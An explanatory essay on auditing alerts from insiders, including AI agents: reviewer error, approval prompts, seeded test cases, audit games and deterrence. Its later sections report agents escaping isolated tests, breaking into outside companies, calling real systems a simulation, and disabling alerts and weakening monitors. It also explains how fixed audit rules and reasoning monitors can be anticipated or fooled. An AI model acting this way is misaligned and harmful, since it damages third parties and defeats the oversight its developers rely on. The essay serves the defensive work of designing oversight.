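The analysts left three cases unanswered. Among the rest, they recognised 19 of 23 real attacks (83%) and wrongly flagged five of 46 harmless cases (11%). These rates give a rough sensitivity estimate of about 2.2 and a threshold only slightly above neutral, much like the neutral reviewer in the example. But a third of the cases were real attacks and the analysts knew that researchers were testing them, so the experiment can't show how they behave when only one alert in thousands is a real attack.

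Analysts who reach the right verdict for the wrong reason may misjudge other alerts. One analyst wrote that the action was fine because it had been prevented, which would justify closing almost any alert about a blocked attack. An analyst who judges by feel may do well on familiar cases, but a colleague can't check the reasoning and an investigator can't use it as evidence. Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations, and one of the weakest came from someone with more than ten years in IT.

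Several analysts also complained that information was missing, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database, which lists the organisation's machines and what they do. The best performers compared the two sources and looked for related events. One of the worst performers finished in 18 minutes and was very confident, but had not opened the details of the alerts. Neither overload nor lack of time explains the errors of this analyst, at least.

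### Approval prompts for AI agents

Malicious cases are even rarer for people who approve an agent's commands than for people who review alerts. Claude Code usually asks the user before running a command that is not on their list of permitted ones. Anthropic considers this check weak even against simple deception, probably because almost none of the commands are malicious and users stop being careful. Most of its users also approve code changes and simple commands automatically, although employees often skim or read the code anyway.

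Signal detection theory predicts something close to this. Suppose that ten in every 10,000 requests would do serious harm. This is the rate used earlier for Auto-review, OpenAI's automated substitute for most of these prompts. A user with a sensitivity of 2 who was trying to minimise mistakes would stop fewer than one in a hundred harmful requests. Approving all 10,000 requests unread would cause ten mistakes, while reading them carefully with a neutral threshold would cause about 1,590, nearly all of them refusals of harmless commands.

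Rarity may not be the only reason. A security analyst has no stake in whether the engineer's USB copy goes ahead, but the user wants the agent to finish its task, and each prompt interrupts other work. Anthropic presents its explanation as likely but reports no experiment that separates these causes.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, reach a similar view from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. Some agents appeared to complete a scientific task, but closer review revealed a shortcut or misaligned data. Passi and Singh argue that an approval prompt can look like supervision when the user has too little information to judge the request. They also argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because its users become complacent.

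Anthropic and Passi and Singh offer observation and argument, but neither measured how many harmful requests people approve. A developer could measure this by adapting the email experiment, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous commands at rates of 1%, 5% and 20% of requests. Without such numbers, it would be unwise to treat approval prompts as a strong safeguard, especially in long tasks that produce hundreds of them.

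### Fewer alerts and more context

Asking reviewers to be more thorough seems to achieve little. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list several failed attempts to stop people from missing targets more often when they are rare. Researchers have made people wait before answering, shown them which parts of the picture they had not looked at, and split each picture in half. Filming people improved their detection overall but did not narrow the gap between rare and common targets.

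Reducing the number of harmless alerts has better support, because it addresses rarity, distrust and overload together. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shift grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage-point drop in the share of targets. At that rate, using ranking to raise the share of real alerts from 1% to 10% would reduce the shift by about half a standard deviation. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, so most of the effect would remain. In the worked example, a filter as selective as AIDA would leave about 20 alerts, 8.7 of them real, which is close to the even split that laboratories use as their baseline.

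However, such a filter wrongly closes some real alerts, and its rules, whether learned or written, are about familiar attacks. If it passes on mostly crude thefts, the reviewer will come to expect crude thefts and, as the luggage game suggests, could overlook other kinds of attack.

More context should improve reviewers' sensitivity. If it raised the stricter reviewer's sensitivity from 2 to 3 and their threshold stayed one unit above neutral, they would recognise 69% of real cases instead of 50%, and their false-alarm rate would fall from 2.3% to 0.6%. Changing the threshold alone would improve one of these figures but worsen the other.

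Moosmann and colleagues' results suggest that giving analysts information isn't enough, since they had it and didn't use it. A set procedure may help. In *‘Give Me Structure’*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) worked with a Dutch SOC to write one. The analyst checks whether the alert is relevant, whether there are related alerts, what is normal for the machine, and whether there is evidence that an attack succeeded. Ten first-line analysts then assessed 80 alerts each. Those who followed the procedure were 2.5 times as likely to assess an alert accurately.

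That is one of the few improvements measured in a SOC, though the result is based on ten people. A second-tier analyst drafted the procedure and a second-tier analyst at the same SOC decided which answers were correct, so the procedure may partly have taught people to answer as that SOC's second-tier analysts would. Following every step also takes time, which an overloaded team may not have.

### Incentives, rotation and second readers

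An organisation's rewards could also move the threshold. Alahmadi and colleagues note that some SOCs judge analysts by how many cases they close, which encourages quick dismissals. In a laboratory search task, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets more quickly and accurately than equal rewards did. An insider programme could give analysts more credit for finding a real case than for closing a case, but only if it also watched for a rise in accusations against innocent employees.

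Other researchers have reduced the effect by falsely telling people that they had missed targets. An employer that tried this would have to keep deceiving its analysts, and would probably lose their trust when they found out.

Rotating reviewers between tasks is common-sense advice, but little direct evidence supports it. Becker and colleagues do not include it among the remedies they discuss. If mind wandering causes many misses, a change of task should help, and Kersten and colleagues cite research in which analysts performed better after training on a wide variety of threats. But rotation does not make real cases more common. It can also move reviewers away just as they have learnt what is normal for a team, which is the knowledge they most often need to judge an insider alert.

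Adding a second reader is a more expensive remedy, and the evidence that it helps is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which reading in pairs reduced the rarity effect and another in which it did not. The negative result comes from a series of experiments in which Wolfe and other researchers tested seven remedies. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of them, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, improved detection of rare targets.

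The benefit of a second reader, like that of a second automated check, depends on whether the two make different mistakes. If each reader independently recognises 50% of real cases, and the team escalates whatever either suspects, the pair recognises 75% of real cases and escalates 4.5% of harmless ones. If both have raised their thresholds for the same reason and find the same cases unconvincing, the pair does no better than one reader.

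Double reading also halves the number of cases a team can cover. In the worked example, one reader per case would recognise 2.5 of the five real cases in the top fifty. Two independent readers could cover only the top 25, so the team would catch more only if those 25 included more than 3.3 of the five. Second readers are therefore worth considering when a team's ranking is very good, but with a poor ranking the time is probably better spent on more cases.

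### Seeded cases

Airports compensate for the rarity of real threats by showing screeners fake ones. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was fake. Authorities use the results mainly to train screeners and check their performance, and a screener whose monthly score is too low has to take further training.

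Becker and colleagues tested whether such seeded cases also make people better at finding real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays of Ls for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of them. Adding 50 seeded displays, each containing a T and followed by feedback, raised the share with a target to 25%. Students then found more of the Ts in the original displays, with no increase in false alarms. In a later version that tracked the eye movements of 32 people, seeding raised detection from 68% to 76%, mostly because people looked at more of the targets. A final experiment indicated that seeded cases work by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback.

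The most important result for insider programmes came from an experiment with two targets, T and O. When every seeded case contained a T, people found more Ts but no more Os. The more often a target appeared among the seeded cases, the larger the benefit. An insider programme that seeds only large downloads would therefore make its analysts better at finding large downloads, but no better at noticing someone who copies a single chip design. Seeded cases need to cover many methods, including inconspicuous ones, but they can't include a method nobody has thought of.

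*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that the bursts of frequent targets also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, but their students were looking for simple letters and almost never raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting artificial cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Double reading is a demanding comparison because it costs far more, so artificial cases could still be better than a single reader without them.

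Seeding uses up audits too. Suppose a team replaces eight of its fifty weekly audits with seeded cases, which raises the share of malicious-looking cases from 10% to about 24%. If the displaced alerts are a random selection, 4.2 real malicious cases remain on average instead of five, and reviewers would have to recognise about 60% of them, up from 50%, to catch as many as before. That is a larger proportional improvement than the rise from 68% to 76% in the eye-tracking experiment. The team would lose fewer real cases by displacing only the lowest-ranked alerts.

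Even if seeding barely improves detection, it measures the recognition rate, which had to be assumed in the worked example. At eight seeded cases a week, a team would have 104 after three months. If reviewers recognised 83 of them, the estimate would be 80%, give or take about eight percentage points. The figure applies only to cases like the seeded ones, and will be too high if reviewers can tell a case is artificial. Seeding also tests only the reviewers. Testing the monitor and filters as well requires inserting an attack at the start of the process.

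Seeded cases are much easier to arrange for AI agents than for employees. A developer can edit a real transcript, as Anthropic did to test its monitor, and add it to the reviewer's weekly selection without harming anyone. If a seeded insider case names a real employee as the suspect, an analyst may start to distrust that person, and if it names a fictional one, the missing colleagues and work history may reveal that the case is false. Google's volunteers avoided both problems because they were real employees who had agreed to behave suspiciously. Whoever runs such an exercise must also stop the case before it reaches investigators, human resources or the police, so at least one person must know which cases are false without telling the reviewers.

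## Spending audits when the insider can anticipate them

In the worked example, reviewers who audit the fifty highest-ranked alerts catch 40% of malicious acts, compared with 3.6% for reviewers who audit fifty alerts at random. Ranking is better against insiders who don't consider audits, because reviewers see the alerts most likely to be real. But the same act ranks in about the same place every week. An insider who correctly guesses that an act will rank below fiftieth can commit it with no chance of a reviewer seeing it, whatever the average catch rate is.

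Schlenker, Xu and colleagues, in *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings*, give the example of a team that inspects only alerts from its most valuable systems. Once an attacker learns this rule, they can target the other systems knowing that nobody will inspect the alerts. Security researchers therefore model auditing as a game in which the defender commits to a way of allocating audits and the insider responds. The usual solution is to make the selection partly random.

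### The deterrence condition

Suppose an insider gains *G* from an act that nobody catches and loses *L* if caught. Let *q* be the chance that a person audits the act, and *r* the chance that this person recognises it. The insider's average payoff is:

(1 − *qr*)*G* − *qrL*

Misuse stops paying when this is zero or less, which means:

*qr* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *L*)

If the loss from getting caught is nine times the gain from the act (*G* = 1, *L* = 9), *qr* must be at least 10%. If reviewers recognise 80% of real cases (*r* = 0.8), *q* must be at least 12.5%, which means reviewing at least one act in eight.

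The required audit rate rises quickly when the insider has less to lose. If the loss equals the gain, reviewers have to audit 62.5% of acts. If the gain is more than four times the loss, even auditing every act would not be enough, because reviewers miss a fifth of them. The engineer who has already resigned may be closer to this position than most employees, since dismissal is no longer a threat.

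Recognising faults matters as much as the number of audits, because the chance of catching a fault is the chance that the affected control is inspected times the chance that the auditor recognises the fault. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor inspects 8 of 20 controls a year and recognises 80% of the faults in them, so the chance of catching a given fault is 32% in one year and 69% over three. The book recommends improving recognition or targeting rather than adding auditors. That may cost less, but even perfect recognition would raise the one-year chance only to 40%, while inspecting twice as many controls would raise it to 64%.

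Raising the penalty seems to take fewer resources than either, but it does more harm to the innocent employees whom reviewers sometimes escalate. If *L* were 99 instead of 9, one audit for every 80 acts would be enough. The economist Gary Becker made this kind of calculation central to the study of crime in 1968.

Harsher penalties can also weaken the incentive to audit. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes a game in which citizens decide whether to commit a crime and inspectors decide whether to inspect. In equilibrium, inspectors inspect just often enough that the expected gain from crime is zero, so doubling the punishment halves the inspection rate. The crime rate stays the same because it depends only on the inspectors' payoffs.

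Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive a similar result for one AI model that solves problems and another that audits it. In their basic model, the solver behaves well with probability:

(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) ÷ (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

The solver's penalty does not affect how often it misbehaves in equilibrium. If the auditor gains 10 from a catch, loses 1 from each audit and loses nothing from a false alarm, the solver misbehaves 10% of the time. If the auditor loses 2 from a false alarm, that rises to 25%, because the auditor has less reason to look. An organisation can avoid this result by fixing its audit rate in advance and keeping to it even when audits find nothing for months.

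### Audit games

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models an organisation that commits to an audit policy in advance. In its example, hospital employees can open patients' records without a good reason. The hospital chooses how likely it is to audit each possible violation and how severe the punishment will be. The employee knows both and picks the violation that benefits them most. Punishment also harms the hospital, because a fearful workplace is less productive.

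Suppose an employee would gain 3 from reading a celebrity's record and 1 from reading a neighbour's, and would lose 3 if caught. The hospital can audit one record a day, and an audit always reveals a violation. If the hospital always audits the celebrity's record, the employee can read the neighbour's without being caught. The deterrence condition requires a 50% chance of auditing the celebrity's record and a 25% chance of auditing the neighbour's. The hospital can therefore deter both violations and have its audit free for other records one day in four, on average.

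But the hospital has to guess what the employee wants. If the neighbour is a former partner whose record is also worth 3 to the employee, a 25% chance of an audit is too low, and the employee gains 1.5 on average by reading the record. Auditing that record on the spare days would have raised the chance to 50% and deterred the employee. Spare audits are therefore useful in case the hospital guesses wrong.

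Blocki and colleagues assume that the insider knows the audit probabilities because they don't want security to depend on keeping the method secret. The insider still can't know which record the hospital will audit on a particular day. Some insider programmes, by contrast, hide their detection logic even from their own IT staff. The two approaches are compatible, since a policy that works when it is public should also work when few people know it.

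The 2013 model has only one audit to allocate. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends it to several auditors who can each examine only certain cases, such as a manager who reviews direct reports or a specialist in financial violations. These restrictions limit the audit probabilities that randomising can achieve. If only two auditors are qualified to examine five possible privacy violations, and each can audit one at a time, the violations' average chance of being audited cannot exceed 40%, however many finance specialists are free.

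Both papers show how to calculate the best policy efficiently, but neither tests a policy on real insiders or on attackers who differ from the one it assumes. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019) also objects that such models treat alerts as a fixed set of targets, which does not fit database audits well. It describes games with a second stage, in which the defender reveals some information after the attacker has chosen a target. In a hospital, the screen could show a warning before the record opens, which might deter the employee without using up an audit.

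### Assigning alerts to analysts

Schlenker and colleagues developed a larger model with advice from the US Air Force, whose systems generate millions of alerts a day. Thousands remain after software removes the insignificant ones. The few analysts who review these work at different speeds and are better at recognising some types of attack than others, so *r* depends on who receives the alert.

The researchers group alerts by severity and by the system they come from. They then calculate what share of each group every analyst should open, assuming that the attacker knows these shares and will choose the system and type of attack that do the most damage. Finding the exact answer takes too long for a large team, but a faster approximation came within 1% of it in small tests.

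In simulations with 20 systems and ten analysts, the defender lost between 1 and 10 points for each undetected attack. The average loss was 7.52 points with the calculated policy, 9.09 when analysts opened the most serious alerts from the most critical systems first, and 9.65 with random assignment. The calculated policy is a useful improvement of about 17% over priority order. But since the maximum loss was 10 points, an average of 7.52 means that analysts still missed the chosen attack at least about three quarters of the time.

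Schlenker and colleagues did not test attackers other than the one they planned for. In their model the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, so a less capable attacker could not do more damage. That guarantee depends on correct estimates of the damage and of which alerts each attack causes. The policy could also catch fewer careless attackers than a plain ranking would.

### Learned alert priorities

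Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, tested their policy against attackers they had not planned for. They assume the attacker sees which alerts are waiting, which ones analysts have opened before, and the probabilities used to make the next selection, but not the selection itself. They also assume that opening any one of an attack's alerts is enough to catch it, so *r* is 100%.

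Their method trains a defender and an attacker in turn, starting with a simple policy for each. In each round, it works out how each side should mix the policies it has. A neural network then learns the best response to the other side's mixture, and that response is added to the side's policies. Training stops when neither side can improve much, which took fewer than 15 rounds. The defender ends up with a mixture of policies that take account of the alerts waiting in the queue.

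The researchers tested this on network intrusions, with about 92,000 false alerts every half hour and budgets of around 1,000 inspections. The learned policy reduced losses by about half compared with dividing the budget evenly among alert types. Inspecting alerts in the detection software's built-in priority order did worse than the even division, which is the clearest evidence here that a fixed order performs badly against someone who knows it. In a second test, on credit-card fraud, losses were typically at least 25% lower than with the alternatives.

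When the defender misjudged how many attacks the attacker could carry out, losses rose by about 5% in the intrusion test and by less than 10% in the fraud test. Misjudging the attacker's strategy mattered more. Against a "greedy" attacker, who chose the most damaging frauds without considering the audits, an older method did 8% to 13% better than the learned policy. But a strategic attacker could make the older method's results almost 18% worse. A team that prepares for a strategic insider therefore misses some careless insiders it would otherwise have caught.

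These results probably overstate how well the method would work against insiders. Each attack in the intrusion test set off between six and more than 2,000 alerts, and inspecting any one of them counted as a catch. An insider may trigger only one alert, and the analyst may misread it. Later work drops more of the assumptions. For instance, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) studies games in which both sides have mistaken models of the situation.

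### Purely random audits

Selecting every audit at random would make the choice unpredictable, but it works badly when misuse is rare. In the worked example, 10 of 1,000,000 weekly actions are malicious. Five random audits a week would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of finding even one of them, so the first find would take nearly 400 years on average. Selecting all fifty weekly audits at random would reduce that to about 38 years.

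Random audits of raw activity don't deter anyone either. With five audits and an 80% chance of recognising misuse when it is audited, an insider would have to lose about 250,000 times the gain if caught for misuse not to be worthwhile. With fifty audits chosen at random from the 1,009 alerts, the loss would still have to be about 27 times the gain. Auditing one alert in eight would take 126 audits a week.

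A few random audits are still worth doing to estimate what the monitor misses. To catch or deter insiders, random audits must be drawn from a much smaller pool.

### Random selection within a high-risk group

Suppose the team always audits the top 30 alerts and uses its other 20 audits on alerts chosen at random from the next 160. Each of those 160 alerts then has a 12.5% chance of being audited, which is the rate the deterrence condition requires when *L* is nine times *G*. Assume the top 30 contain four real cases and the next 160 contain another four. The table compares this mixture with the alternatives.

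| Weekly audits | Real cases caught (of 10) | Chance of catching the act ranked 20th | Ranked 100th | Ranked 500th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 4.0 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Top 30, plus 20 at random from the next 160 | 3.6 | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| 50 at random from all 1,009 alerts | 0.36 | 4% | 4% | 4% |

With the mixture, the team makes 0.4 fewer catches a week against careless insiders. But an insider whose act ranks between 51st and 190th can no longer be sure that nobody will read the alert. Whether the mixture is worth using depends on how many insiders know or can guess the selection rule. There may be few of them in an ordinary company, but they are probably the ones who plan most carefully.

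The mixture also puts more innocent employees under suspicion, because the 20 random audits include only half a real case on average. A team should tell its reviewers that these people were chosen at random, since reviewers may otherwise treat the selection as evidence against them.

### Random checks by cheaper models

The mixture still gives no protection against acts that rank 500th. People can't cover that part of the list, but software can, as in OpenAI's check of a random 5% of unflagged traffic. Such checks involve a compromise between cost and coverage. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses simple rules to decide which of an agent's actions a language model should examine before the agent carries them out. On a public test, this reduced the number of model checks per run from 8.15 to 2.33, but the share of harmful runs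 detected fell from 81.5% to 72.8%.

Fixed rules are as predictable as a fixed ranking, so a developer could add a random selection from the actions the rules don't select. That test had about 5.8 such actions per run. Checking one in eight of them would add about 0.7 checks per run, for a total of just over three, fewer than half the original eight. Zhang and colleagues did not try this, so its effect on detection is unknown.

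Automated checks can also make the shortage of human reviewers worse. If a model examined a random eighth of the million actions in the worked example and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would add about 1,250 alerts a week, more than the monitor raises now. The sample would contain only 1.25 malicious acts on average. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) reaches the same conclusion in an economic model of regulators, where partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence. When people must review what the AI flags in that model, its false-positive rate matters as much as how intensively it monitors.

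It would therefore be better to have the model reread the 819 alerts below the high-risk group and promote a few of them into the random pool. Promoting 20 would increase the pool from 160 to 180 and reduce each pooled alert's chance of an audit only from 12.5% to 11%. Promoting 200 would reduce that chance to below 6%.

### Whether AI agents respond to deterrence

The deterrence condition assumes that the insider has something to lose and thinks about it beforehand. Employees generally do. They lose income and reputation if they are dismissed, and may go to prison if they are prosecuted. An AI agent has no salary or career, and it's unclear what would take the place of *L*.

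Training is one possible penalty for an AI model. Agarwal and colleagues apply Becker's theory to AI models, but they say that a model has an "incentive" only in the sense that training makes some behaviour more likely. A penalty changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the model doesn't need to fear the penalty or even know that it exists. Audits that never lead to a change in the weights don't have this effect, however frequent they are.

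Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested whether audits during training improve behaviour. They trained small models against an automated scorer that the models could exploit, for example by confidently stating invented details. In an audit, two scoring models that were more reliable judged the answer instead, and the trained model was penalised if its original score had been much too high. They varied the audit rate and adjusted the penalty so that the product of the two stayed constant.

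With no audits, judges preferred the model's answers after this training to its answers before it 66.6% of the time. Auditing 2% of answers with a heavy fine raised this only to 67.2%, while auditing 20% with a fine one-tenth as large raised it to 71.4%. In Becker's theory, the two policies should deter equally. They differed partly because a rare, enormous fine lets a few answers dominate a training update. The result supports frequent, mild correction during training, but it is hardly evidence that a deployed agent would weigh the risk of getting caught.

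Wang and colleagues also found that random audits improved the answers about as much per audit as targeted ones. That finding won't transfer to a search for sabotage, because exploiting the scorer was common in their experiment, so a random audit had a good chance of finding something to correct. Under targeted audits, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold that triggered an audit, as though the model had learned to stay under it. The excess was too small to rule out chance, and the models had one to two billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier models.

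OpenAI does not change the training reward when a misalignment monitor flags a sample. It gives up this possible deterrent so that its models don't learn to hide misconduct.

A model that reasons about its situation might respond to audits without any training on them. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* considers an agent that cannot tell whether a task is real or a test. This uncertainty might make a misaligned agent behave as its developer wants, or lead it to reveal itself during a test. Both outcomes help the developer. But the argument requires an agent that cares about what happens after the test, and the developer would have to know what the agent cares about to choose an audit rate.

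The limited evidence on how models react to oversight is mixed. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had AI agents set prices in a simulated market with two sellers. Such agents tend to drift above competitive prices. Vetoing prices brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive level, and asking for one revision moved DeepSeek-Chat V3 below it. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices too high under vetoes, revision requests and passive logging. The study doesn't test deterrence directly, because a veto is not a punishment, but it suggests that developers can't assume a policy that works on one model will work on the next.

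### Early discovery

If audits may not deter an agent, their main value may be in detecting problems early. When each act has an independent 10% chance of being caught, the first catch comes on average at the tenth act. An insider who acts until caught succeeds nine times on average, so misuse breaks even when the loss from being caught is nine times the gain from each success. There is a 35% chance that the first ten acts all go uncaught.

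An employee who misuses access once a month takes ten months to reach the tenth act. A hundred copies of an AI agent, each misusing access once a month, reach it in about three days. Once an audit catches one copy, the developer can withdraw the model, or correct it and replace every copy, whereas dismissing one employee does nothing about the others. An audit rate that may fail to deter any single copy can therefore protect the developer quite well against the whole group.

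This fails if the copies share a method that reviewers don't recognise. Correction can also fail, because training a model not to repeat what it was caught doing may leave the cause in place.

Delays in reading alerts also remove much of the benefit of audits. If a hundred copies each commit one harmful act a month, they commit about 23 more during a week in which the decisive alert waits in a queue. Reading alerts a week sooner would therefore prevent more harm than doubling the audit rate, which would bring the average first catch forward by five acts. Neither measure can replace prior approval for irreversible actions, because at these rates the first act has a 90% chance of going through.

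## Where real cases are missed and how misses are measured

Some misuse goes uncaught because no monitor covers it. In other cases, the evidence is in a log that nobody reads, a reviewer dismisses a correct alert, or someone notices but doesn't tell anybody who can act. Official inquiries and companies' own reports show at what stage several well-known cases were missed. These cases are a biased sample because somebody eventually discovered each of them.

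### Activity that no monitor covered

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave each other messages and get online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to look for answers to the test.

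OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors covered many of its advanced training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not these tests. This gap was risky because the agents being tested had instructions to attack software and lacked the safeguards that OpenAI gives its released models.

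Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed or failed to act on several other warnings. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
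| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to the tests and let them continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service that agents had overloaded | OpenAI rebuilt the service, revoked credentials and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its own data |
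| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI investigated and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI has since closed the gap in coverage. Under *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. A developer that can't monitor them all could start with tasks that no model has ever solved, because agents with no legitimate way to finish were apparently the most likely to look for another way. Such tasks made up 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board.

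Anthropic had a different coverage problem when it looked for past incidents. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which its models might have had internet access, and found three cases where a model had broken into real companies' systems. The AI agents it used for the search left out a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR and found a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic could not have found by reading the original 141,000 more carefully.

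It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to a Claude model for review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about break-ins over the internet, but it provides little evidence about sabotage that stayed within Anthropic's own systems, because the first scan selected only for signs of internet access.

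Anthropic's search would have been much easier if it had kept a reliable list of which tests could reach the internet, because it would not have had to guess which transcripts to read. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on these incidents, argues that companies buying such tests should be able to find out months later whether a faulty configuration affected their tests.

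### Records that nobody read

The January transcript existed for about seven months before anyone at Anthropic examined it. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001, left a similar record. In his last few years of spying, he checked whether his colleagues suspected him by searching the FBI's computerised case files for his own name, his home address and terms such as "dead drop" (a hiding place where spies leave material for their handlers).

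The system logged Hanssen's searches, and the FBI listed many of them in the affidavit it filed when it arrested him, but by then he was already the suspect. In 2003 the US Justice Department's inspector general recommended that the FBI audit its systems for employees trying to find out whether they were under investigation. A simple rule that flagged anyone who searched for both their own address and "dead drop" would have flagged Hanssen, and it would produce few false alarms because few people search for both. Flagging searches for one's own name would produce many, because plenty of innocent people look themselves up.

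The FBI also had enough investigators. It spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer for Hanssen's crimes, which greatly harmed that officer. Reading the search logs for a few hours would probably have been more useful than most of that work.

Old records are easier to use when the insider is an AI agent, because a developer can have models reread everything. At fifty transcripts a week, human reviewers would need about 3,500 years to read the 9.2 million that Anthropic's first scan selected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale, and that even Anthropic did not find a January incident until August.

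According to SC Media, two of the outside organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the activity before Anthropic told them about it.

### Correct alerts that reviewers dismissed

The 2013 breach of Target began outside the company, with a password stolen from a contractor, but it shows how real alerts can be missed. According to a 2014 analysis by staff of the US Senate Commerce Committee, Target's malware detector raised alarms on 30 November and again on 2 December, when stolen data began to leave the network. The first alarm therefore came early enough for Target to have prevented the theft of about 40 million card numbers. Target learned of the breach from the Justice Department on 12 December.

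Target says its team evaluated the activity and decided that it did not need immediate follow-up. If so, analysts reviewed the alert and misjudged it, which more staff or a shorter queue might not have prevented. Target has not explained what the analysts looked at or how long they spent on it, so lack of time could still have contributed.

OpenAI's responders made a similar decision on 27 June with more information. They worked out that agents in the tests were using a shared internal service to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run, and the break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later.

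Security tests are supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack, so "it's only the test" must usually be the right explanation for such an alert. In this case the activity did come from a test, but that didn't mean it was allowed. Responders also had to ask whether the agents were attacking their assigned target or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

A monitor can also mistake a real incident for a simulation. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, while writing repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later checked which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifiers shipped with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and those in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. But new monitors that read an agent's reasoning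 after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

Anthropic's staff had been persuaded by much the same thing. Their first public account, in July, described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had called the internet a simulation. The staff now think that the models were biased towards concluding it was a simulation, and that they relied too heavily on what the models wrote.

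One of Anthropic's experiments suggests a remedy. Researchers gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual commands from the incident, without the preceding reasoning, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. A developer could therefore have one monitor read an agent's reasoning and another read only its actions and their results. Tsegai and colleagues did something similar when they had a second agent challenge a verdict without seeing how the first had reached it. The first monitor would be better at finding stated bad intentions, and the second would be harder to persuade.

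### Warnings that stopped partway

Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified documents in an online chat group until his arrest in April 2023. The Air Force inspector general's report, published that December, found that people in his unit knew of as many as four occasions when he had looked at intelligence he didn't need for his job. A colleague saw him taking notes on it, supervisors told him to stop, and he was caught looking again some months later.

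His colleagues had recognised the behaviour as suspicious without the help of a monitor, though the unit also had no controls to track what people printed. According to the inspector general, a few who knew most of the story deliberately withheld details from security officials because they feared the officials would overreact. If any of them had come forward, the leak would probably have ended several months sooner.

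Harsh penalties may deter an insider, but colleagues who expect a severe response to any report will hesitate to make one, especially about somebody they think is merely curious. An insider programme that handles minor concerns quietly should receive more reports of them.

At OpenAI, the late-May observation was not escalated. OpenAI gives no sign that anyone held it back deliberately. Its technical report notes that agents' misconduct doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so a research team might have seen only an odd result in behaviour that a security team would have treated as a breach. The company has since clarified when to escalate such behaviour, which teams must respond and who can stop a run.

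It has also changed what responders do when they are unsure. After the most severe alerts from its reasoning monitors, they should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule would probably have stopped the tests on 27 June, since the responders had confirmed the activity instead of ruling it out. But a noisy monitor can now halt legitimate work, so the rule depends on a low false-positive rate.

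An alert may also never reach anyone because the insider has interfered with it. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI found cases of its agents interfering with an internal monitoring system in this way.

### A breach detected in fifteen minutes

In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Business Today reports that this let the team investigate while training was still running. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened their isolation, according to Diario TI.

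In July, by comparison, the agents regained internet access on the 8th, and OpenAI did not receive the decisive alert until the 19th. The two cases began in a similar way, so the faster detection is a real improvement, but it doesn't show how many other escapes went unnoticed.

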